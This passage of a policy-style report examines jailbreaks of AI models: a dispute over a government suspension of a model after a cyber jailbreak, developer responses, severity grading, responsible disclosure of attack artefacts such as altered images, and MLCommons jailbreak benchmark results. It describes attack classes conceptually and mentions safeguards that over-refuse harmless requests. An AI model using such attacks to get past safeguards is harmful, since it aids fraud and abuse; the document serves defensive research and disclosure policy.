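Anthropic based its case on a comparison with weaker models. It found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had identified in the Amazon report. All eight models it tested on the exploit demonstration could reproduce it, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic argued that recalling models over such narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases across the industry.

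The government thought the danger was much greater. White House adviser David Sacks wrote that it was hard to call a bypass to a cyberweapon anything but serious, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He also said Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports a stronger claim from administration officials, that Amazon and five other companies had opened up the full cyber abilities of Mythos. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had never refused to fix anything and that officials had given it no details in their first call.

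Officials also had concerns beyond the jailbreak. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that the letter cited the risk of military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere obtaining the models. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation and not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the concern, which makes it hard to compare the government's evaluation with Anthropic's tests.

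Most of the outside experts who commented publicly sided with Anthropic. More than 80 security executives and specialists signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* summarises their view that models of this class are good, but not uniquely good, at finding vulnerabilities. The letter is weaker support than the number of signatures suggests, because Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the Amazon report. Her account doesn't match the officials' claim about full cyber abilities, though she may not have seen everything the government had.

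Senator Mark Warner accepted that the government might sometimes need to restrict a model but objected that it had no transparent process for doing so. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) makes the same criticism.

The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that the outputs in the Amazon report weren't especially dangerous. It is less conclusive about the technique, which might have produced more dangerous outputs if someone had asked for them. Trying the technique on vulnerabilities that weaker models can't find would test this. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but neither its posts nor the officials' public statements describe such a test.

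By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak provided no capability gain and would be graded CJS-0. Anthropic's most controversial case would therefore probably receive the lowest grade on the scale it published. That doesn't make the scale wrong, and Amazon, whose report started the dispute, is helping to draft it. But the case shows that a jailbreak's grade can depend heavily on who chooses the tools for comparison.

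### Five ways to respond

A developer can add or tighten a classifier, retrain the model, monitor for misuse, restrict access or withdraw the product. These measures can be combined, as Anthropic did with classifiers, monitoring and access controls in a 2025 safeguards plan. The speeds in the table are rough estimates, and the last column is based on analysis because the Fable 5 case provides no evidence about images.

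| Response | Speed | Costs and side effects | What it can do about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Days to weeks | Extra computing for each request; more false alarms | Can read words in pictures and check answers; may miss a request divided between picture and text |
| Retraining | Weeks to months | Expensive; can cause new refusals or weaken other abilities | Can change how the model itself responds to pictures, though usually only in part |
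| Monitoring | Hours to days, if logs exist | Less privacy; often acts after the harm | Can find repeated use of a known picture, but means storing users' photographs |
| Restricted access | Hours to days | Shuts out legitimate users | Can switch off image uploads or photo editing and leave text working |
| Withdrawal | Hours | Everyone loses the product | Blocks every kind of input, but can't recall pictures people have already made |

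A classifier that checks the model's answers has an advantage against image attacks on VLMs. The answer is text, so the same check works whether the request was typed, spoken or hidden in a picture, while a classifier that checks only requests has to handle each route separately. Image generators need a classifier that checks the finished picture, and it may have trouble determining whether the person shown is real or has consented.

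A safeguard's false alarms can harm the people it should protect. If Tarnfield extracts the text from every uploaded picture and blocks any picture whose text looks like fraud, it will also block a customer who photographs a suspicious message to ask whether it is a scam. Tarnfield should test the filter on pictures like that before deploying it. Moussouris has complained that overactive safeguards do similar damage in cybersecurity by keeping defenders from finding bugs that attackers can still exploit.

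Retraining deals with the cause more directly, but it rarely stops a whole class of attack. The developer also has to repeat its other safety tests, because a retrained model may behave differently on requests unrelated to the jailbreak.

Monitoring works only if the developer keeps records. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and it admits that this hurts its standing with customers. The harm would probably be greater for images, since a photograph may show a child, a medical condition or the inside of someone's home. A developer could keep fingerprints of known attack images and delete the rest sooner, but a small change to a picture may defeat a simple fingerprint.

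Access restrictions can be targeted. The US government let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again five days before the public regained access to Fable 5. For an image jailbreak, the developer could disable uploads for new accounts, or stop the system from editing photographs of people, while engineers work on a better fix. Switching off all image input is also quick, but blind people who use the product to describe their surroundings would lose it.

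Withdrawing a hosted model is the fastest complete response. Anthropic did so in less than five hours, but this cut off a product that it says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The developer of an open-weight model can remove the download page, but existing copies will keep working.

Anthropic has promised to begin preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks. It is also creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. A sensible response to Tarnfield's fraud jailbreak, which doesn't justify withdrawing the model, would be to turn on monitoring the same day, add a tested filter within a couple of weeks, and include the attack in the next version's training.

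The tester should then check the fix with the original 120 requests. The model helped with about 3% of them when they were typed, so a filter that treats words in pictures like typed words should leave around four successes. Even if there were none, the true success rate could be as high as 2.5%. Tarnfield would need about 300 attempts without a success to support a claim that it blocks the attack more than 99% of the time.

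### Who checks the grade?

Developers usually grade the jailbreaks of their own models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that companies have a reason to play down safeguard failures, because they like to boast that their safeguards have withstood outside testing. Many of the grading rules are also secret, and a finding one developer considers critical may barely interest another. Even FAR.AI, with its contacts at these companies, finds that they dispute its severity ratings and decide on their own when to update their safeguards.

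The developer is well placed to grade severity first because it has the logs, knows which safeguards were active, and can start within the hour. It can also grade dangerous outputs without sending them to anyone else. But grading by the developer becomes a problem when nobody can challenge the result.

Reviewers can't lower a CJS level, which gives some protection, but a developer could still seek a low grade by arguing that some other tool already does the same thing. If accepted, that argument would bring the capability gain to zero and end the grading. Publishing the list of comparison tools and the results for each would make the claim much easier to check.

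The independent appeal that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would let an outside expert check the developer's severity grade, and published statistics on overruled experts would discourage developers from routinely grading too low. An appeal takes time, so the developer should put a temporary fix in place while the grade is in dispute.

Outsiders can have interests of their own. Amazon had invested in Anthropic and sold it cloud services, and the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military use of its models. The government's grading was no more open than a developer's. Lawmakers wrote to the Commerce Department to ask how it evaluated advanced models and what distinctions it drew between them (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). An independent expert should therefore have no stake in either side, and should publish reasons as well as a grade.

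The newsletter Resilient Cyber proposes giving the scale to a neutral body, such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks. OWASP is already developing its own scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project and so has an interest in the proposal, but the change would stop the companies that receive the grades from controlling the rules.

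Cybersecurity specialists are the obvious choice to hear appeals about cyber jailbreaks, but they have no special insight into sexual images of real people or coded racist memes. Appeals about such images need reviewers who work with victims of image abuse, and appeals about the memes need reviewers who know the targeted community.

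## Deciding what to publish and what to withhold

Once developers have had time to respond to a jailbreak, the finder has to decide how much to publish. A paper can help both attackers and defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe judge which side gains more by considering whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, whether each side can use it, and whether a fix exists and can reach the people who need it. Their framework covers only security, so the scientific value of openness is a separate argument for publishing.

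### Would attackers find it anyway?

Publication makes little difference to attackers who already know a method or could easily work it out. That includes almost every attacker when the method is putting text inside images, because the idea is public and takes no special skill. Imperceptibly altered images are harder to make, but they are just as easy to copy.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply a method but not to discover it. If a researcher publishes only a description of how to alter an image, the zone consists mainly of people with some training in machine learning. Publishing the altered image as well extends the zone to anyone who can upload a file.

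Researchers often defend publication by saying that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this and ask what they would want the whole field to do. That seems right, because every group could use the same excuse. Shevlane and Dafoe would also ignore the argument that a paper adds little to the existing literature, which seems too strict. If an identical image has been on a public website for a year, withholding another copy protects nobody. The argument is much weaker for a paper that combines public methods into a more effective attack.

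### Can both sides use it?

An attacker can use a finished attack image immediately, but defenders differ in how much they need it. The model's developer needs it to reproduce the attack and test a fix, and the finder can send it privately. A company that runs someone else's model mainly needs to know that the risk exists and which filter helps. An ordinary user can do little except choose another product.

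Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) argue for publishing more in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, on the grounds that attackers will always find time to rebuild an attack from a paper, whereas defenders are busy and benefit from ready-made code. They cite a 2022 report by the security company Rapid7, which found that attackers began using more than half of widely exploited software vulnerabilities within a day of disclosure. That speed puts defenders at a disadvantage, but it is also a good reason to withhold working code until a fix is out.

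Some of the most useful findings for defenders are nearly harmless to publish. For example, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* that ordinary text classifiers can catch visual jailbreaks by checking the model's answers. A company can act on this finding without seeing any attack images.

### Does a fix exist, and can it spread?

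A developer can fix a hosted model centrally, but an open-weight model is more like a physical lock. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a researcher who in 2003 published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace each building's whole system of locks. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible, though publishing was normal in his own field, computer security.

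The locksmiths' concern about the details was reasonable, but tenants also had an interest in knowing that their locks were weak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave similarly argue that policymakers, users and the public should be told that a jailbreak exists when it is safe to do so. Such a warning can leave out the method.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software vulnerabilities would. They were writing in 2020, mainly about systems that imitate people's writing or voices, where the vulnerability is people's trust in each other. Jailbreaks are more like software flaws, so the case for publishing them is stronger. Even so, a single decision to publish or withhold a whole paper is too crude, because its parts differ so much in who can use them.

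### What each artefact is good for

The table lists what a jailbreak study could release. The judgements are based on analysis and assume that the attack still works on at least one model.

| Artefact | Value to science | Value to defenders | Value for misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate success rates | Others can compare results, if the study reports its control and margins of error | Show how urgent the problem is | Little, beyond confirming that the attack works |
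| Names and versions of models | Others can check the result | Tell users what to avoid or filter | Point attackers to the weakest model |
| Class of mechanism | Connects the finding to earlier work | Tells engineers which inputs to examine | Little for a known class, possibly a lot for a new one |
| Redacted examples | Show what counted as a success | Help people recognise the attack | Depends on what the authors removed |
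| Prompts and images | Allow exact replication | Needed to test a fix | A working attack that anyone can copy |
| Attack code | Allows tests on new models | Generates examples for training defences | A supply of new attacks |
| Harmful outputs | Others can grade them again | Help train classifiers that check answers | May be the harm itself, such as a recipe or an abusive picture |

Success rates are more sensitive the more detailed they are. An attacker learns almost nothing useful from reading that image attacks succeeded on 20% of requests across eight models, but a criminal could use a table with a separate rate for each model and each kind of crime to choose which model to download.

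Whether to name the model is harder to decide. If a paper refers only to "a leading commercial model", readers can't check the result or protect themselves. For a hosted model, it is usually best to name the exact version once the fix is in place or the embargo has ended. Naming an open-weight model will help attackers for as long as copies exist, but the businesses that run those copies also need the warning.

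The class of mechanism is usually safe to publish if it is already well known. If it is new, the idea may be the most valuable part of the paper. Shevlane and Dafoe note that even a publication without code often prompts others to make the method easy to use. An attack that seems too weak to matter may also become more effective over time. Azulay and colleagues found that many of their attacks failed because the model misunderstood the picture, so better models may be easier to attack this way.

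Redaction protects people only if it removes the part someone could misuse. If a paper cuts the model's harmful answer short but shows the full attack, readers can use the attack to ask for the answer themselves. Shrinking an attack image is unreliable because its text often stays readable and some adversarial changes may survive. A redrawn diagram that contains no working input is safer.

Scoring code and attack code call for separate decisions. Scoring code lets others check the calculations, and its release rarely helps anyone attack a model. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that attack code helps less skilled people most, because experts could rebuild it from the paper. AI coding agents have probably made it easier for less skilled people to do the same, so authors who withhold attack code should also consider carefully how much detail the method section contains.

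Publishing harmful outputs is seldom necessary, because readers can usually judge a result from the grading rules, the scores and a short description of what the model produced. Some outputs are also illegal to share, whatever their scientific value.

### Four decisions from 2026

Azulay and colleagues told the affected developers about their visual jailbreaks before publishing. Liu and Lao released nearly everything and told no leading developer. Their imperceptibly altered images mostly disrupted answers without controlling them. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) described repeated text attacks on three commercial models, withheld the prompts and told nobody. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) withheld the attacks in a text-only benchmark but offered authorised reviewers access.

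| Work | Notice to developers | Public | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azulay and colleagues | Before publication | Code, example prompts and pictures, shortened answers | The rest of the harmful answers in the examples |
| Liu and Lao | None to leading developers | Images, code, answers, scores and a web demonstration | Nothing significant |
| Owiredu-Ashley | None | Evaluation code, logs, scores and an attack-writing model | Attack prompts and two of the five test objectives |
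| Maple and colleagues | Under a standing benchmarking policy | Overall grades, pooled results and scoring rules | Attacks, code and detailed results for each system |

Azulay and colleagues say they reduced the risk of misuse by concentrating on leading models whose developers could build defences. They notified those developers before publishing, which gave them a chance to act, but the paper's impact statement gives no dates and doesn't describe the developers' responses. Two of the six models were versions of Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model, so no fix could reach every copy. Notifying developers was right, but publishing complete prompts with shortened answers is harder to defend, because the prompts are the part an attacker could reuse.

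Liu and Lao released almost everything and gave several reasons for doing so. Their main result was negative, and withholding the data would have made their criticism of other research impossible to verify. The attack rarely planted the chosen message, it used methods and model weights that were already public, and it targeted small open-weight models. They didn't contact any leading developer because their one attempt on GPT-4o had failed.

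Verification is a good reason to release material, but it doesn't require every item they released. Their dataset includes the models' answers and a saved record of the AI judge's decisions, so anyone can recalculate the results without running the attack. To confirm that the images produced those answers, researchers need the images themselves, but they could request them. The web demonstration lets a visitor choose an attack, upload a photograph and download an altered version. It contributes little to verification and lets people without technical skill create the altered images.

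The low success rate means the release probably did little harm. It is more worrying that Liu and Lao published before systematically testing commercial models, since they acknowledge that such a test could change their view of disclosure. People had downloaded the dataset about 300 times in its first month, and nobody can take those copies back if a later test finds that some of the images work on a commercial model.

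Owiredu-Ashley withheld the exact wording of the attacks because it could help attackers without adding much for researchers. He did not notify any developers because the general techniques were already known and he had found no new technical vulnerability. But it is useful for developers to know that a familiar technique still works, and they could test the exact prompts and add them to their training data. Developers were best able to use the prompts, yet they received no more information than the public.

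The release includes scoring tools, which are reasonable to share, but Owiredu-Ashley's list of released items also includes a language model that he trained to write attack prompts without refusing. Someone with that model may not need the withheld prompts, so releasing it works against the aim of withholding them. The logs are another risk because the system stores each attack prompt in the same record as the judges' scores. Authors who withhold prompts have to remove them from every file in the release.

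Researchers can ask Owiredu-Ashley for the withheld material, and he offers summaries of the two missing objectives to verified AI safety researchers. This is better than no access, but one person has to check each requester's identity and decide whom to trust. An institution could do this more consistently, and researchers could still make requests if his email address changed.

### How MLCommons controls release

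MLCommons, a consortium that runs shared AI benchmarks, treats each release as irreversible because nobody can recall a published result. It also judges material by the worst harm that could realistically follow, rather than the harm that would typically follow. For each category, Maple and colleagues considered:

- how severe and widespread the harm could be, and whether anyone could reverse it
- whether the content has a lawful use
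- whether attackers lack information, or have the information and lack materials
- how sophisticated the likely attackers are.

The harm a leaked answer can do depends partly on whether a criminal lacks information or materials. If they already know how to make something but can't get the ingredients, another description adds little. But a leaked answer could matter a great deal for weapons that kill indiscriminately, because specialised knowledge is one of the main barriers to making them.

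Judging a finding by its worst case can be too restrictive, because almost any finding could lead to something terrible through a long enough chain of events. Considering only realistic cases keeps the rule from forbidding everything, but people will disagree about what is realistic. The rule makes most sense for weapons, where one mistake could kill many people. If applied strictly to hateful memes, it could suppress examples that the targeted communities need in order to recognise such memes.

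Maple and colleagues publish an overall grade for each system, but pool the results for each category of harm and class of attack across all systems. They also publish the scoring rubric and the automated judge's error rates. Authorised reviewers can see the attack prompts, the code, the answers and the judge's settings. Withholding the prompts also protects the benchmark, because developers could train a model on published prompts and improve its score without making it much safer.

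The most contested question is whether to publish one system's results on one category of harm. For indiscriminate weapons, Maple and colleagues expect never to publish anything more detailed than results pooled across systems. They looked just as closely at child sexual exploitation, where the content has no lawful purpose, but child-safety experts advised them that results for each system would be valuable to organisations that respond to this abuse. MLCommons expects to publish those results in future versions.

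The same figures would show offenders which model to use, but an offender who is already breaking the law can find that out by trying several. A children's charity can't do so without specific legal authority. Publishing the results would therefore give the charity information it has no lawful way to get, and would save the offender some time. This argument for the advice is an inference from the law on testing rather than the experts' stated reasoning, and it is weaker for offenders who wouldn't have bothered to compare models.

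An MLCommons member organisation suggested publishing such sensitive results only with margins of error. Version 1.0 can't meet that condition, so Maple and colleagues withheld the results for each system in every category of harm. The automated judge makes more mistakes than they consider acceptable. It also gives only yes-or-no verdicts, so any margin they calculated would account for sampling error but not for uncertainty in the verdicts.

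The sample is also small, with 24 original requests in each category. If a system gave one answer to each and five were unsafe, the measured rate would be 21%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 40%. Running several attacks on the same 24 requests doesn't solve this. A company named on such evidence as the worst in the industry for child exploitation could fairly complain, and a charity might monitor the wrong product.

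The credibility of withheld evidence depends on who checks it. So far, the controlled access has included a review of the attack code by one of MLCommons' member organisations. This helps catch mistakes, but a reviewer from outside the consortium would give sceptical readers more reason to trust the results.

### What most papers do

These four works explain their decisions in more detail than many papers do. Lent and colleagues examined 80 peer-reviewed papers on language model security, published at natural language processing (NLP) venues from 2019 to 2024. Of these, 41 did not discuss ethics, and none declared using coordinated disclosure. Only 37% discussed possible misuse. Some researchers working on defences claimed that their work carried no risk, while another group warned that attackers could study its defence to get around it.

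Researchers may have notified developers without saying so in their papers. Many of the papers also tested attacks on older models, or on small ones the researchers had trained themselves, where there was less to report. But Lent and colleagues found the same lack of disclosure statements in papers about newer commercial models. They also note that researchers can easily run an attack on twenty models but have to contact each developer by hand.

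The same survey found that 36% of the papers had no usable code, counting broken links and empty repositories. Lent and colleagues consider this a failure because they think public disclosure should normally include code that helps defenders. Their recommendations are to:

- notify the affected parties 60 to 90 days before publication, and state in the paper that this happened
- make a best effort to alert the providers and hosts of open-weight models
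- release demonstration code when appropriate, and otherwise explain why not.

They add that authors who can't release their code should ask whether to publish at all. The question is reasonable, but the answer will often be yes. A paper can warn people effectively without any attack code if it includes a sound control, gives dated model versions and identifies the class of attack, provided that independent reviewers have seen the evidence.

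Security researchers seem to report disclosure more often. Acar (2025) examined all 1,154 papers published at top-tier security venues in 2024 and found that they reported ethics inconsistently. The papers strongly emphasized ethics board approval, protection of human subjects, and responsible disclosure, but seldom discussed how the harms of the research compared with its benefits. A jailbreak study may involve no human subjects and still release a dangerous image, so an ethics board's approval doesn't settle what to publish.

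### What conferences require

Conferences can change these habits because researchers need their papers accepted. The most detailed current rules come from USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference. USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) sets out the rules for the 2027 conference:

| Subject | Rule for 2027 |
|---|---|
| Ethics | The conference strongly encourages an ethics appendix but no longer requires one; reviewers still assess ethics and may reject a paper over it |
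| Artefacts | Every paper needs an "Open Science" appendix that lists its artefacts or explains why the authors can't provide them |
| Dangerous material | Authors may keep artefacts from the public because of "adversarial risk", but should let reviewers see them in confidence if possible |
| Disclosure during review | Authors may tell developers or the public about a vulnerability, and may post a preprint |
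| Embargo | Authors can ask to delay publication until the first day of the conference, 11 August 2027 |

USENIX has loosened its ethics rule. For the 2026 conference, authors had to attest that they had considered the ethics of their research and their plans for after publication, and the chairs could reject a paper without review if its ethics statement was missing or inadequate. According to the new call, most papers use established methods and need little ethical analysis, which leaves more time for the risky ones. This may be efficient, but it relies on authors noticing that their own work is risky, and the survey by Lent and colleagues gives little reason to be confident that they will.

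The artefact rule suits jailbreak research because authors can share attack images with reviewers and withhold them from the public, as long as they explain why. For 2026, USENIX already required authors to share artefacts during review or explain why they couldn't. In the 2027 call, it also recognises that a non-disclosure agreement may prevent a researcher from sharing artefacts even with reviewers. Readers of papers based on private bounties should therefore check whether anyone outside the company has seen the evidence.

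Machine learning and language conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and the ACL meetings publish much of the research on jailbreaks. According to Lent and colleagues, papers at major conferences have to follow the Association for Computing Machinery's Code of Ethics, but a general code can't settle every case. The 41 papers that didn't discuss ethics had all passed peer review under that system. Azulay and colleagues' ICML 2026 paper included an impact statement, but it covered disclosure in a single clause. Authors should read the call for papers for the year they submit, because requirements can change from one year to the next, as when USENIX relaxed a central one.

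Peer review can reveal a vulnerability. Lent and colleagues retell a dilemma in which an anonymous manuscript describes a severe flaw in a product, and one reviewer works for the company that makes it. The reviewer must choose between protecting the company's users and keeping the manuscript confidential. Authors can spare reviewers this choice by notifying the company before they submit.

### A worked decision

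Suppose a university researcher finds an imperceptibly altered picture that makes Wrenfield, an invented open-weight vision-language model, more likely to help with fraud. Wrenfield helps with 4% of her 200 requests when she attaches the original picture and 45% when she attaches the altered one. With permission, she runs the same test on Oakline, an invented commercial assistant, and the rate rises from 3% to 18%. The terms of a third invented product, Pellam, prohibit testing, but its developer has said it uses the same image encoder as Wrenfield. Pellam is probably vulnerable too, though a shared encoder doesn't prove it.

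She first considers who could use the picture. Criminals may know that such attacks exist, but they don't have this one, which anyone could use without skill. Oakline and Pellam can protect their users centrally, but Wrenfield's developer can't fix the copies that people already have.

The worst realistic outcome is that thousands of fraudsters share the picture and some victims lose their savings. That is serious, although other tools can also write scam messages. This risk justifies withholding the picture, but not keeping the problem secret.

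On the morning of 26 January 2027 she notifies all three developers, and later that day she submits a paper to USENIX Security. She offers Pellam's developer the picture through a secure channel so that the developer can run the test she isn't allowed to run. She also contacts the main companies that host Wrenfield and recommends a filter that checks its answers. The embargo lasts 60 days, until 27 March.

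On that date she publishes a short warning. USENIX permits this during review, though she should avoid publicity that seems meant to tell reviewers who wrote the paper. A coordinator such as CERT/CC could issue the warning for her. If the conference accepts the paper, the details will come out on 11 August, 197 days after her notice, so the developers will have much longer than the embargo period.

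| Artefact | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Success rates | Publish, with the controls and margins | They show the size of the problem without showing how to cause it |
| Model names | Publish Wrenfield and Oakline; describe Pellam as untested unless its developer confirms the result | Users need the warning, and a guess could mislead them |
| Class of mechanism | Publish "imperceptibly altered image" and the probable role of the encoder | Other developers can check their own products |
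| Method details | Leave out the settings and training targets | A complete recipe would make withholding the code pointless |
| Examples | Publish the original picture and describe the answers in general terms | Neither contains the attack |
| Altered picture | Give it to affected developers, reviewers and vetted researchers only | Old copies of Wrenfield will stay vulnerable |
| Scoring code | Publish | Others can check the calculations |
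| Attack code | Same restricted access as the picture | It could produce replacements for any picture that developers block |
| Harmful answers | Keep them securely for regrading and don't publish them | Fraudsters could send them to victims |
| Defences | Publish general advice and give any specialised detector to developers and hosts | Attackers could practise against a public detector |

The last row follows Shevlane and Dafoe's warning that people can often train an attacking system to evade a detector. The researcher can still recommend checking answers in general, because that advice doesn't give an attacker a copy of the detector to practise on.

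The encoder is the most debatable entry. Naming it helps the makers of other products but also suggests where to aim a new attack. She could leave it out of the March warning and include it in the August paper, after trying to contact other companies known to use it. If a fourth company developed it, that company should receive notice in January with the others.

Some facts would change the decision. If the attack worked on only 1% of requests and failed in a proper test on the commercial products, she could reasonably publish the picture so others could verify the result. If it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, she should publish only pooled results and share the answers only with authorised specialists. If the picture leaked in February, she should bring the warning forward and help hosts recognise the file.

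The university should handle requests for the restricted material, with someone other than the researcher checking each applicant's identity, purpose and security. It should also record refusals, so that a rejected critic can ask for another opinion. The statement in her paper could read:

> We notified the developers of Wrenfield, Oakline and Pellam on 26 January 2027. We did not test Pellam. We have published the scoring code and anonymised scores. We are withholding the altered image and the code that made it because existing copies of Wrenfield remain vulnerable. Reviewers had access to both, and researchers working on defences can apply for access to the university's research data office, which will answer within 30 days.

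## Turning findings into benchmarks, standards and law

A jailbreak report usually helps one developer fix one weakness. Before findings can affect what buyers demand or regulators require, somebody has to collect many attacks, sort them by how they work, build a repeatable test and turn the model's answers into a score. MLCommons, the benchmarking consortium, has documented these steps in unusual detail.

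### Building a test from known attacks

MLCommons takes all its attacks from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions. Maple and colleagues describe a scheme with eight categories and 17 mechanisms that assigns each attack to the one mechanism most responsible for its effect. Without such a rule, two people could file the same attack under different headings, and nobody could check how much a test covers.

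A jailbreak that a bounty's non-disclosure agreement keeps secret can't enter the benchmark through any of these routes. The scores therefore reflect attacks that are already widely known, and a system that scores well may still be vulnerable to attacks that only its developer knows about.

For version 1.0, released in October 2026, MLCommons started from about 12,000 practice prompts. It kept those that drew an unsafe answer from at least two of 12 models, and favoured the ones that most models answered safely. Two reviewers then chose 24 short, clear requests in each of 11 hazard categories, 264 in all. Because of this selection, the results don't measure how often a system fails on harmful requests in general.

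Each system gets every request in its plain form and again after an attack has transformed it. A group of AI models scores each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and again from 0 to 2 on whether it gives practical help. In nine of the 11 categories, a 2 on either score makes the answer unsafe. In the other two, privacy and sexual content, only the score for practical help counts.

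### The resilience gap

MLCommons summarises the effect of the attacks in one number:

resilience gap = safe-answer rate without attack − safe-answer rate under attack

If a system answers safely 90% of the time without an attack and 70% of the time with one, its gap is 20 percentage points.

Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) reported the first results, from version 0.5, in *AILuminate Security*. Across 39 text systems, the safe-answer rate fell 19.8 points, from about 80% to 60%. Across five systems that take text and images, it fell 25.3 points, from about 83% to 58%.

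The larger gap for images doesn't show that images are the more dangerous input. The image test used different requests and covered only five hazard categories and two attacks. One of those attacks always worked on one system and never worked on another, so replacing it could have changed the average greatly. MLCommons also chose systems that were easy to run, skipped any that didn't work and kept their names secret.

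Version 1.0 tested eight named open-weight systems. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without attacks to 18.65% with them. The table shows six of the 11 hazards.

| Hazard | Unsafe without attack | Unsafe under attack | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 |
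| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Privacy | 17.71% | 20.60% | 2.89 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| All 11 hazards | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 |

The largest gaps are for hazards that systems almost always refuse when asked plainly, which makes sense because an attack can only remove refusals that exist. But the baselines come from small samples. The 1.56% for violent crimes is three unsafe answers out of 192, from 24 requests to each of eight systems.

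The overall gap fell from 19.8 points to 7.57 between versions, but MLCommons also changed the systems, requests, attacks and judge, so the drop isn't evidence that models became safer. The three smaller systems had a mean gap of about 21 points, close to the earlier result. If 7.57 is a plain average over systems, the five larger ones must have had a mean gap of about zero.

### Why some gaps are negative

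Three of the larger systems, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers when attacked than when not. Maple and colleagues list several possible causes but can't yet tell which is right.

The system may not have understood the transformed request. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 10 of 100 plain requests. An attack then disguises the same requests, and the model understands only 40 of them and gives unsafe answers to six of those. Its gap is −4 points because its overall unsafe rate fell from 10% to 6%, but its rate on the requests it understood rose to 15%. A more capable model might understand all 100 and give many more unsafe answers.

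The judge may also have failed to decode a disguised answer and marked it safe. Or the system may have recognised the form of the attack and refused without considering the content. This stops the jailbreak, but the system may also refuse harmless requests in the same form. Maple and colleagues therefore want people to read resilience scores alongside measures of capability, because a system can be perfectly safe by doing nothing.

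The judge's errors make all of these rates hard to interpret. On answers that people had graded, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. At those error rates, it would flag about 38% of the benchmark's answers even if every one were safe, but it flagged only 11.08% and 18.65%. The graded answers must have been harder to judge than the benchmark as a whole, perhaps because they included fewer plain refusals. Nobody can use the published error rates to correct the results, because the usual correction would give a negative number of unsafe answers.

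### Using the scores to decide on a release

Goel and colleagues designed the gap to fit into ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. A company could set a maximum gap for each hazard, refuse to release a model that exceeds it, and test again after every update. It would keep the benchmark version, the logs and the reasons for its decisions for auditors to check.

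A company should limit the unsafe-answer rate under attack as well as the gap, and set the rate limit according to how bad the harm is. A limit on the gap alone would be a poor rule. In version 1.0, sexual content would pass any such limit because its gap is negative, while child sexual exploitation, with a gap of 9.57 points, might fail. Yet under attack, systems gave unsafe answers about sexual content more often than about child sexual exploitation.

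The grades also need careful interpretation because MLCommons compares each system with a reference system. "Good" means an unsafe-answer rate between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference system's rate. If the reference system gave unsafe answers 20% of the time, a system that did so 29% of the time would still be "Good".

### The missing image test

Goel and colleagues expected the image test to catch up with the text test by version 1.0. But version 1.0 covers only text, and excludes attacks through images and on image generators. In March 2026, MLCommons' *The Performance and Representation Gap* announced a multimodal benchmark on culturally specific risks for that summer. It seems not to have been released by early December, and MLCommons' *Expanding AILuminate* describes text-and-image evaluation as research in progress. The 2025 results from five unnamed systems therefore appear to be the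 consortium's only published jailbreak scores for image input.

Version 1.0 also leaves out the hosted commercial models that many buyers use. MLCommons says this is because the terms of service may prohibit adversarial testing and because it can't control what a hosted provider keeps. Restrictive terms therefore deter individual testers and also deprive buyers of comparisons.

### Other public scores

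Several organisations publish scores for commercial models or their developers. FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave runs, launched a ranking of safeguards in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades whole companies. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index for people choosing a model, and Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* adds results as new models come out.

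| Score | What it measures | Image attacks |
|---|---|---|
| *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, July 2026 | The cost of finding a universal jailbreak for weapons or cyberattacks | Included in the pool of techniques, with no separate result |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Experts' opinions of nine companies' safety practices | Not mentioned in the published method |
| Artificial Analysis, December 2026 | Refusing harmful requests while still answering harmless ones | Not mentioned in the launch description |
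| Gray Swan, November 2026 | For chemical and biological misuse, the chance that one attempt breaks the safeguards | Not mentioned in the summaries |

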